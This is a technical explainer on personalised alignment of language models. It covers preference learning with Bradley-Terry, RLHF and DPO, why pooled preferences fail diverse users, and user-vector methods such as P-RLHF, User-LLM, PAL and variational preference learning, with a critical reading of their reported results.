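# Personalised alignment of language models through a separate learned preference representation

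## What it takes to fit one language model to many people

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and most of its users share the same copy. Personalised alignment means getting that copy to answer each person the way they prefer, whether that is shorter or longer, plainer or more technical, or with more or fewer caveats. The reward $r(x, y, u)$ is a number that measures how well response $y$ to prompt $x$ suits user $u$. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states the goal as finding, for every user, the policy (the rule for producing responses) that makes this reward highest on average. These policies need not be separate models, because they can share almost everything.

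Developers ordinarily fit a language model to the preferences of many people as if they were one person. One family of methods instead keeps a single pretrained base model for all users and represents each person by a user vector, a short list of numbers that stands for that person's preferences.

### Learning from choices

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, of which a person chose one, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability of a choice to

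$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero is a coin flip, and with a gap of 2 people pick the better response about 88% of the time.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a score. Training adjusts it to minimise, over all the pairs collected,

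$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which pushes the score of the chosen response above the score of the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model $\pi$ against that score:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Training rewards the model for responses that score well and penalises it for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the copy it started from. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

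This takes two rounds of training, and the reinforcement learning is fiddly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best policy for the RLHF objective has a known form, $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for $r$ gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

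$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Each DPO update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. DPO and RLHF are designed to reach the same optimum, so what follows applies to both.

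### A population split 60 to 40

None of these formulas includes a variable for the person who made the choice. Suppose 60% of users always prefer long answers and 40% always prefer short ones. In the pooled data, the long answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model fits that rate with a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of length. The model would fit the same gap to a population in which everyone mildly prefers long answers and picks them 60% of the time, because the two populations look the same in data that doesn't record who made each choice.

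A model trained on this reward lengthens its answers for everyone, and it overshoots. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share $p$ of raters prefers a response, the optimal policy produces it with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, p^{1/\beta}$. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to write either kind of answer, the odds of 1.5 to 1 go to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model writes the long answer 98% of the time. (A real training run will stop somewhere short of the optimum.)

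Slocum and colleagues propose a training objective that can bring the output back to 60/40. That helps if the model's answers should reflect the range of views in a population, but it doesn't help match an answer to the person asking. A model that writes long answers at random 60% of the time gives people the length they want in $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of cases, which is worse than the 60% it would get by always writing long ones. Only a model with some information about the user can do better than 60%.

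Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but isn't available to the reward model. One of their main examples is the annotator's identity. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. This ranking reflects which responses people prefer but not how strongly they prefer them. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot collects feedback mostly from well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the few who needed it.

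Pooling can also produce preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models may fit every individual's choices but not the population's. The length example shows this if we add a medium answer and let each user follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a gap of 2 between the scores of neighbouring lengths. The 60% give longer answers higher scores, and the 40% give shorter answers higher scores. The pooled data then favour long over medium 57.6% of the time, and medium over short at the same rate. Bradley-Terry scores that match both figures must predict that long beats short in about 65% of comparisons, but the true figure is just under 60%.

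*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) analyses the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and the average satisfaction a trained model delivers. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio can grow exponentially with the sharpness of users' choices, and for some ways of sampling the comparison pairs it has no upper limit. These are worst cases, not typical ones. An alternative training method, Nash learning from human feedback, keeps the ratio much lower in Yang's analysis, but it still produces one model for everybody.

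### The case for learning personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the alternative in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. The paper argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well, and that the mismatch grows as more tastes are considered. Arithmetic supports the second claim. If users split 60/40 on each of three independent tastes, only 22% are in the majority on all three. With ten such tastes, the figure is 0.6%.

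Gârbacea takes up several objections. To the charge that personalisation costs too much, the answer is that cheap per-user modules exist and that a handful of examples per person can be enough. Others worry that a model with a different behaviour for each user leaves nothing to audit or hold to account. Here Gârbacea proposes limits: style, tone, length and level of expertise may vary with the user, while factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that harms third parties must stay the same for everyone. The objection about manipulation is harder to meet. A system that stores what a person finds persuasive can use it on them. Gârbacea's first reply, that pooled models also manipulate people by homogenising them, is rather thin, since homogenising needs no file on anyone's weak points. The later proposals are more to the point: users should be able to inspect, correct and delete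 what a system has learned about them. (A bare vector of numbers is not something a user can easily inspect, and the paper itself prefers interpretable preference models to opaque user embeddings.)

The paper's main empirical support is a 15 to 30% gain for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark built from individual users' records. This is limited evidence that the models satisfy users, because LaMP tests whether a model can reproduce the tag, rating or headline that a particular person produced. Xie and colleagues treat imitating a user and satisfying a user as different problems. For example, someone who writes sloppy emails may well want a model to write tidy ones.

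### Why not a model for each person

The obvious way to serve individuals is to fine-tune a copy of the model for each of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that each copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, needs 350 GB of storage, so a hundred copies need 35 TB.

Their remedy, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, rests on the guess that fine-tuning changes a model in relatively few independent directions. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves a matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

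$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they hold about 66,000. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and $B$ starts at zero so that the model initially behaves exactly as before. For GPT-3, storing only $A$ and $B$ cut the file for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB, and a hundred versions plus the shared model came to 354 GB. An operator can avoid any slowdown by adding $BA$ to $W_0$ in advance, but then requests from users with different LoRAs are awkward to process in one batch.

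Storing a private LoRA for every user still takes a lot of space in a large service. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPPU ("One PEFT Per User"), a 2024 method of this kind, stores 4.19 million numbers per person, or 8.60 GB for 1,024 users. The paper's own system, LINEUP, fits eight numbers per person, which take up 16 bytes. It needs 151 MB for the same 1,024 users, nearly all of it for shared parts that do not grow with the number of users. At the same rates, a million users would need over 8 TB with OPPU and less than 200 MB with LINEUP.

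Whether eight numbers can be enough depends on how much of a private LoRA is specific to its user. Sui and colleagues tested this by extracting the 32 most common directions of change from one group of users' LoRAs and measuring how much of other users' LoRAs lay along them. On four LaMP tasks, 54 to 68% did, compared with 0.8% for random directions. Private LoRAs therefore store much of the same material repeatedly. Sharing also helps when data is scarce. Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions with a system are often too few to learn much from, and that data from similar users can make up for this.

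### Soft prompts and the key-value cache

The easiest way to personalise a model is to describe the user's preferences in the prompt, which requires no training. A soft prompt replaces the words of such an instruction with trained vectors. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) learn these vectors by backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, and keep the model's weights fixed. The vectors do not have to match any real word, so they can take values that no written prompt could produce.

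Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had earlier used a more powerful version that places trained vectors at every layer of the network, where they affect later tokens as preceding text would. With 0.1% as many trained numbers as full fine-tuning, it matched full fine-tuning at describing tables of data in words but fell somewhat short at summarising news. Li and Liang suggested giving each user a prefix, which would allow one batch to mix requests from several people, but their experiments were on tasks rather than users. Hu and colleagues found prefixes hard to train, and a prefix also uses up some of the length available for text.

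How a prefix affects a language model depends on attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) explains, the model computes three vectors for every token at each layer: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. This cache grows with every token.

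*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that Llama-3-70B, a widely used open model, needs 0.33 MB of key-value (KV) cache memory per token. A user history of 10,000 tokens pasted into the prompt would occupy 3.3 GB throughout the conversation. A prefix effectively adds a few precomputed entries to the cache, and ten entries would take 3.3 MB. A user vector that enters the model elsewhere may need no cache memory.

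### Turning choices into a vector

One can fit the vector to each person by gradient descent, like any other weight. But if a person has made only four choices, many different vectors will be compatible with them, and a method that settles on one will be overconfident. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder for data in general. The autoencoder handles this problem by treating the vector as a latent variable $z$, which is not observed and has to be inferred.

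For personalisation, let $D$ be the choices one person has made. The machinery has these parts:

- The prior $p(z)$ describes what to assume before seeing any choices. It is usually a bell curve centred on zero in each dimension.
- The encoder $q(z|D)$ is a network that takes the choices and returns, for each number in $z$, a best guess $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$.
- To get a concrete vector, one draws random noise $\varepsilon$ and sets $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. Writing the draw this way lets the training signal flow back into $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
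- The decoder $p(D|z)$ takes the vector and assigns a probability to the choices the person made.

Training the encoder and decoder together maximises the evidence lower bound, so called because it can never exceed the log-probability of the data:

$$\log p(D) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|D)}\big[\log p(D|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|D)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation rewards vectors that predict the person's choices. The KL term charges for every departure from the prior.

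The 60/40 population shows how the two terms trade off. Without a vector, the best prediction for each choice is 60% long and 40% short, which gives an average loss of 0.67 in units of log-probability. A one-number vector that places a user clearly in one camp, say with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, removes nearly all of that loss but adds a KL penalty of 2.3. Over ten choices, the vector reduces the prediction loss by about 6.7, well above the penalty. Over two choices, the reduction is only about 1.3, so the encoder does better to return a less certain estimate closer to zero, which is sensible when it has little evidence about the user. If the balance goes wrong, the result can be posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns much the same answer for everyone and the decoder ignores it.

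### The common pattern, and three meanings of "without retraining"

Most systems in this field, whether or not they use a variational autoencoder, have the same layout. A preference encoder turns evidence about a person, such as preference pairs, past writing or a profile, into a user vector. The vector can go into a reward model as an extra input, or into the base model through an adapter, a small trained part that lets the vector change what the model writes. In guided decoding, the vector stays outside the base model and helps to score candidate text during generation.

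*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Profile-to-PEFT. The base model summarises the user's history, and a search tool adds the past items most relevant to the current request. A frozen text-embedding model turns the summary and these items into a vector. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, converts that vector into a complete LoRA. This takes a single pass for a new user, with no training, and Tan and colleagues measured it as 33 times faster at deployment than OPPU.

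Papers of this kind often describe personalisation as "without retraining", which can mean three things. The first is that the base model's weights never change. This is true of almost everything in this area, including all three approaches that *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares: one LoRA for all users, a LoRA trained for each user, and a LoRA generated for each user. The second is that developers train the shared parts once for everybody, after which a new person requires no training. The third is that each new person requires training only a small module. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), for instance, represents users by learned prefixes with 130 times fewer numbers per person than OPPU.

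| Approach | Base model | Shared parts, trained once | Training for each new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned model | changes | none | all weights |
| OPPU | frozen | adaptation to the task | 4.19 million numbers |
| LINEUP | frozen | bank of LoRA pieces, correction maps | 8 numbers |
| Profile-to-PEFT | frozen | hypernetwork | none |

Studies disagree on whether moving down this table reduces accuracy. According to *Aplaud* (2026), shared modules save resources but reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues found the opposite on LaMP and its long-text companion, where Profile-to-PEFT beat OPPU on average without any training per person. It predicted the tags users gave to films with 44% accuracy, against 39% for OPPU, although OPPU was well ahead at sorting news articles. When Sui and colleagues ran both methods on an older base model and different groups of users, OPPU won on five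 of six tasks and led by 62% to 52% on film tags. LINEUP, with its eight fitted numbers, beat both on every task. Each team's own method won overall in its own tests, and neither team asked users which answers they preferred.

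## The first user vectors, 2023 to mid-2024

The first systems of this kind appeared between late 2023 and mid-2024. They used small base models that developers have long since replaced, so their scores are out of date. Their designs are still worth knowing because later systems reuse parts of them and face the same difficulty in working out what a new user likes from only a few choices.

### One model for each named preference

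Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, did without a user vector. They wrote down six preferences in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or exhaustive, friendly or unfriendly. For each preference they trained a separate version of Tulu-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators. A user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers gets a model whose weights are an average of the three matching versions:

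$$\theta_u = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1,$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights of version $k$. The attraction is the cost. Ten pairs of opposites make 1,024 combinations, but merging needs only 20 trained models. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, they trained two more models. The rival method in their tests, a single model trained on every combination, had to go through training again on all 16.

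GPT-4 and 24 crowd workers compared the outputs, judging them against assigned preferences rather than their own. Excluding ties, the merged models beat Tulu-7B, which had the preferences written into its prompt, in 55% of GPT-4's comparisons and 62.5% of the crowd workers'. In comparisons with the single model, GPT-4 favoured the merged models 53% of the time, while the crowd workers favoured the single model 56% of the time.

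Jang and colleagues call their approach "declarative" and acknowledge its main limit. Somebody has to name a preference before anyone can train a model for it, and users have to know which of the named preferences are theirs. The system cannot represent a preference that nobody listed, even one that shows plainly in a person's choices. The alternative is to record who made each choice and let training find the differences between people. A vector of learned numbers can store those differences without naming them.

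### A vector for every known user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, took this step with a method called P-RLHF. Each preference pair carries the identifier of the person who made the choice, and each identifier has its own soft prompt, usually ten trained vectors that go in front of the request. This is the user vector, and it has two parts:

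$$e_u = e_0 + o_u.$$

Everyone shares $e_0$, and each person has their own offset $o_u$. For GPT-J, the 6-billion-weight model in the first experiment, an offset has about 41,000 numbers. A more compact variant builds each person's soft prompt as a weighted mix of $K$ shared prompts, so only $K$ numbers are personal.

The training objective, P-DPO, applies the DPO loss twice to every pair. If $m(e)$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in that loss, computed with the soft prompt $e$ in front of the request for $\pi$ but not for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the objective is

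$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \sigma\big(m(e_u)\big) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(m(e_0)\big).$$

The first term fits the user's own vector to that user's choices. The second fits $e_0$, the vector used for an unknown user, to the same choices, so $e_0$ comes to summarise the pooled preferences of all users. Training also adjusts one LoRA that all users share.

An unknown user gets $e_0$, so the model's responses are roughly what ordinary DPO would have produced. If the user has written a description of themselves, the model also takes that text as input. Li and colleagues did not test giving unknown users their own vectors after they had made a few choices.

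The first experiment used Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Li and colleagues took the ten busiest annotators and overwrote their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. P-DPO predicted 91% of their choices on new pairs, compared with 59% for ordinary DPO. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, the figures were 94% and 25%. On annotators outside the training data, both methods scored 55%, below the 64% from always predicting the longer summary.

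The model wrote empty summaries for the three simulated users who always preferred shorter text. Li and colleagues count this as a success, since under the Bradley-Terry model such a user has a reward that peaks at length zero. The result also suggests that simulated users may be poor substitutes for real people, because hardly anyone who likes brief summaries wants an empty one.

A second experiment treated the six preferences from *Personalized Soups* as six users, and GPT-4 made over 8,000 choices for each. GPT-4 also judged the results. P-DPO won 91% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and 70% of comparisons with the starting model when that model was given the true preference in its prompt. The second figure is more interesting, although a 7-billion-weight model from 2023 was not good at following such instructions.

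In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated and chose between models' replies. The preferences came from real people, but the judge was GPT-4o, which played each user based on a profile and past ratings. P-DPO won 62 to 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. These results are weaker than they look, because a tie counted as a win for both sides and there were only 76 test cases, giving a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A variant that used only the learned vector, with no written profile, won 51% on those cases and 65% on a larger set of 256.

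### Vectors from activity histories

P-RLHF looks up a user's vector by their identifier, whereas *User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) computes vectors from the user's past activity. The input is a list of events, such as films watched, each with a title, a genre and a rating. A small encoder, first trained to predict the next event in such lists, turns each event into a vector, so a sequence of vectors represents each user. An optional step compresses a sequence of 50 vectors into 16 with almost no loss of accuracy.

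These vectors reach the language model through cross-attention, in which the keys and values come from the user's history $E_u$ instead of the text so far. The layer adds the result to its own output $o$:

$$o \leftarrow o + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(o, E_u, E_u).$$

Ning and colleagues also fed the same vectors to the model as a soft prompt. Cross-attention did better on six of eight tasks and worse on one.

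The User-LLM paper compares its method with a model fine-tuned to read the history as text, using records from MovieLens (film ratings), Google reviews and Amazon reviews. The next film a person watched was among User-LLM's top five guesses 15.4% of the time, against 14.0% for the text version. User-LLM correctly identified a Google reviewer's favourite category in 86% of cases, against 74%, but was slightly worse at predicting the next place reviewed. Keeping the language model frozen and training only the encoder and its connections reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. A history of 200 films takes 2,500 tokens as text and 32 as vectors. The paper's headline 78-fold saving is an estimate of computation based on the ratio of those two counts, not a measured running time.

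In principle, the method needs no further training for a new user who already has a history. Ning and colleagues did not test this, because every test user had also supplied training data, with only the last event held back. The tasks also provide little evidence of which answers people prefer. A person's "favourite" genre, for instance, is the most frequent one in their history. A viewing record may not show whether someone prefers short or long answers to their questions.

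### Ideal points and prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) went back to learning from choices, with a much smaller description of each person. It builds on the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. In this model, each person has an ideal point in a space of possible items and tends to pick whichever of two items is nearer to it. This can describe somebody who wants a short summary but not an empty one.

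Locating a separate ideal point for everybody would take many choices per person. PAL instead assumes that each user $u$ is a blend of $K$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$, which all users share:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, p_k, \qquad w_{uk} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk} = 1.$$

The weights $w_{uk}$ are the user vector. In version A, a network $f$ maps the prompt and response to a point, maps the ideal point into the same space, and scores the response by squared distance:

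$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - f(a_u) \rVert^2.$$

The paper omits the minus sign and treats a lower score as better. A function such as the logistic converts the difference between two scores into a choice probability.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, length and technicality, and $f$ leaves ideal points unchanged. One prototype, at $(0, 0)$, represents a preference for short, plain answers, and the other, at $(2, 1)$, for long, technical ones. A user with weights 0.75 and 0.25 has the ideal point $(0.5, 0.25)$. If this user chooses between a shorter answer at $(0.5, 0)$ and a longer one at $(1.5, 1)$, the squared distances are 0.0625 and 1.5625. The gap is 1.5, so the user picks the shorter answer with probability $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. For a user with the weights swapped, the probability is 18%. One number is enough to distinguish these users, because their weights sum to 1 and they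 share the prototypes and $f$.

Version A gives a person the same ideal point for every prompt. In version B, the prototypes are functions $g_k$ of the prompt, and an inner product replaces the distance:

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle f(y), z_u(x) \rangle, \qquad z_u(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, g_k(x).$$

The sign convention here follows *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which describes a reimplementation of PAL where a higher score is better. In this example, a terse answer maps to $(1, 0)$ and a full one to $(0, 1)$. For a programming question, the first prototype points to terse and the second to full, so the user with weights 0.75 and 0.25 scores the terse answer 0.75 and the full one 0.25, and picks the terse one 62% of the time. For a question about a diagnosis, both prototypes might point to full. The same user, with the same weights,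 then picks the full answer 73% of the time.

### How well PAL predicted choices

PAL predicted the Reddit annotators' real choices correctly 59.3% of the time with one prototype and 59.7% with five, so allowing for different types of people barely improved accuracy. Chen and colleagues blame the data, with some justification, because the dataset's creators gave annotators a rubric and kept only those who agreed with the creators. Disagreement is also rare in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, where different users who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

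PAL's striking results come from disagreement that the researchers added to the data. They tinted the Pick-a-Pic images and assigned half the users a preference for warm colours and the other half a preference for cold ones. PAL reached 95% accuracy on this data, against 75% for a reward model that treats all users alike.

In the conference version of *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reused the artificial length preferences from P-RLHF and added a test on new users. For each new user, they froze all the shared parts of the model and fitted only that user's weights, from ten choices. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

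| Method | Known users | New users | Choices from each new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 59 | 55 | 0 |
| P-DPO | 91 | 55 | 0 |
| PAL, version A, text model frozen | 53 | 50 | 10 |
| PAL, version B, text model frozen | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| PAL, version B, text model trained too | 93 | 92 | 10 |

The paper presents the last row as a 36-point lead over P-DPO on new users. However, its method had seen ten choices from each new user while P-DPO had seen none, and the two methods were tested on different sets of new users. The task is also about as easy as it could be, because users fall into two groups, never choose wrongly, and reveal their group with a single choice.

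### Placing a new user

Chen and colleagues also support the use of prototypes with a proof. For a linear form of version A and a large enough population, they show that the number of choices needed from each known user grows with $K$. Under the best earlier guarantee, which did not use prototypes, that number grew with the dimension of the text model's representations, which may be in the thousands. For a new user, the error from having only $m$ choices shrinks like $\sqrt{K/m}$, so halving it takes four times as many choices. In simulations where users were true blends of the prototypes, new users needed about 40 choices before predictions for them were as accurate as those for known users.

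Forty choices are a lot to ask of a new chatbot user, but with fewer the fit can be badly wrong. In the version A example, a user with weight $t$ on the long-and-technical prototype picks the shorter answer with probability $\sigma(3 - 6t)$. If a new user makes a single choice and picks the shorter answer, the best-fitting value is $t = 0$, which describes someone who strongly prefers short, plain answers and would make that choice 95% of the time. But a user exactly halfway between the prototypes would make it half the time. After ten such choices, eight of them for the shorter answer, the estimate is a more believable 0.27.

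More choices do not help when no blend of the prototypes matches a user's preferences. Every blend in the example lies on the line between $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. A user who wants short, technical answers, at $(0, 1)$, is off that line, and the nearest blend is $(0.4, 0.2)$, which is short and rather plain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive, but leave that to future work.

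Later papers use PAL as a baseline. *PerSPL* (2026) still runs it on OPT-350M, the small model used in its original release. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) ranks it below a reward model with no personalisation on data from PRISM's real users. Fitting the weights directly also gives no measure of uncertainty. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (August 2024) replaced the fitting with an encoder that infers a user's vector, and the uncertainty in it, from a few choices.

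## Inferring a user's preferences from a few comparisons, August 2024

In the PAL example, a new user had made a single choice, and the best-fitting weight gave a 95% probability that they would make the same choice again. A more careful method would average the predictions from every weight from 0 to 1, counting each in proportion to how well it explains the choice. This gives a probability of about 70%, which is more sensible after a single observation.

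Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a network to estimate a user's preferences from a few comparisons. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues at the University of Washington introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The network makes its estimate in a single pass over a person's labelled pairs, so it needs no further training for a new user. The only information VPL needs beyond that used in ordinary RLHF is a record of which choices came from the same person.

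### From labelled pairs to a reward

VPL follows the pattern of the variational autoencoder, with the user vector as the latent variable $z$. In the version for language models, it works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, taken from the model's internal state at the last token. The model is frozen at this step, so developers can compute the vectors once and store them.
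2. A small network called the pair encoder takes the two vectors of a labelled pair and the label, and returns one vector for the pair.
3. A self-attention layer, which lets the pair vectors influence one another, combines them into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in $z$. Together these define a Gaussian, or bell curve, over user vectors.
4. The system draws a $z$ from this Gaussian and joins it to the vector of a new prompt and response. Another small network turns the result into a reward $r(x, y, z)$.

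Eight labelled pairs contain sixteen responses, which would make a long prompt. VPL compresses them into a vector of 512 numbers when the language model is GPT-2 and 1,024 when it is Llama-2-7B. PAL uses far smaller vectors, with only a handful of weights. Several methods from 2025 also use small vectors, because they represent each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared rewards.

Training does change the language model that reads the new response in step 4, by fitting a LoRA to it. Poddar and colleagues found that the encoder learned well only if they repeated each training example four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other choices.

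### The training objective

Let $D_u$ be a sample of user $u$'s labelled pairs, and let $(x, y_w, y_l)$ be another choice by the same user. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|D_u)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big],$$

where the outer average runs over users and their choices. This is the evidence lower bound with a weight $\lambda$ on the KL term. The first term is the Bradley-Terry log-probability of the user's choice, with $z$ as an extra input to the reward, and it trains the encoder and the reward model together. The second term keeps the Gaussian close to the prior $p(z)$ and so discourages overconfident estimates.

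In the standard derivation $\lambda$ is 1, but Poddar and colleagues set it to 0 for the paper's main language experiments, which removes the second term. Drawing $z$ at random can only make predictions worse on average than using the single best $z$, so the optimal spread is then zero. The result is an ordinary encoder trained with some noise, and its $\sigma$ does not reliably measure uncertainty about a user's preferences.

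The uncertainty can also disappear when the model is used. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a reimplementation of VPL that sets the spread to zero during evaluation. This gives the same response the same score every time, but predictions then rest on one best guess, as they do in PAL. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) later found a different failure, in which the reward model may learn to ignore $z$.

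### Rewards on different scales

Many sets of rewards fit the same choices because only the gap between rewards matters. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, rewards of 100 and 50 for two responses predict the same choice as rewards of 50 and 0. This kind of shift is fairly harmless, since adding a constant to all of one user's rewards doesn't change which response is best for them. A difference in the size of the gaps causes more trouble.

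Suppose Ana always picks the shorter answer and Ben always picks the longer one. For Ana, training arrives at a gap of 5 between the two answers' rewards, which gives her choices a probability of 99.3%. For Ben, it happens to arrive at a gap of 50, which gives his choices a probability of almost exactly 100%. Both fits are nearly perfect, so minimising the loss does little to make the gaps equal. If a developer trains one policy on both users' rewards, Ben's preference counts ten times as much as Ana's, although the data give no evidence that he cares more.

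The remedy is to replace each reward by the probability that the response would win a comparison:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big],$$

where $y'$ ranges over a pool of other responses. If the pool contains only the rival answer, Ana's two answers score 0.993 and 0.007, and Ben's score 1 and 0. The two users now have almost equal weight.

This is a Borda count for one person, so it again ignores the strength of preferences. The score also depends on which alternatives are in the pool. If nine of ten responses in the pool are poor and the tenth is good, a mediocre answer scores about 0.9 and an excellent one about 1, even if the user finds the mediocre answer useless. In a simulated maze, where an agent had to reach the goal each user preferred, win probabilities led to more successes than raw rewards. Dividing each user's rewards by their average,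 a simpler fix, failed badly. The language experiments needed no rescaling, because they tested only which of two responses received the higher score.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A distribution over $z$ can also help decide what to ask a new user. A good question is one whose answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about $z$ as much as possible. If $a$ stands for the answers to a set of questions, the expected reduction is the mutual information

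$$I(z; a) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(z \mid a)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

In the 60/40 population, the uncertainty about a user's camp before any questions is 0.97 bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). A question that the two camps always answer differently removes all of it. If each person gives their camp's answer only 88% of the time, the question removes 0.45 bits. A question that everybody answers the same way removes nothing. Neither does one that everybody answers at random, so it isn't enough to look for questions with unpredictable answers.

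Poddar and colleagues apply the formula by brute force. They sample many candidate sets of two to eight questions and run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (256 for a set of eight). They treat all patterns as equally likely and keep the set with the largest expected gain. They run this search once, after training, and every new user gets the same short questionnaire, so later questions do not depend on earlier answers.

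In the simulated control tasks, chosen questions performed as well as twice as many random ones. The paper's appendix reports a larger reduction, from eight questions to about two. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the method could transfer to language models but did not test it there. Their models for the main language data would have been poorly suited to such a test, because the method relies on the encoder's spread and those models were trained with $\lambda = 0$.

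### Distributional preference learning

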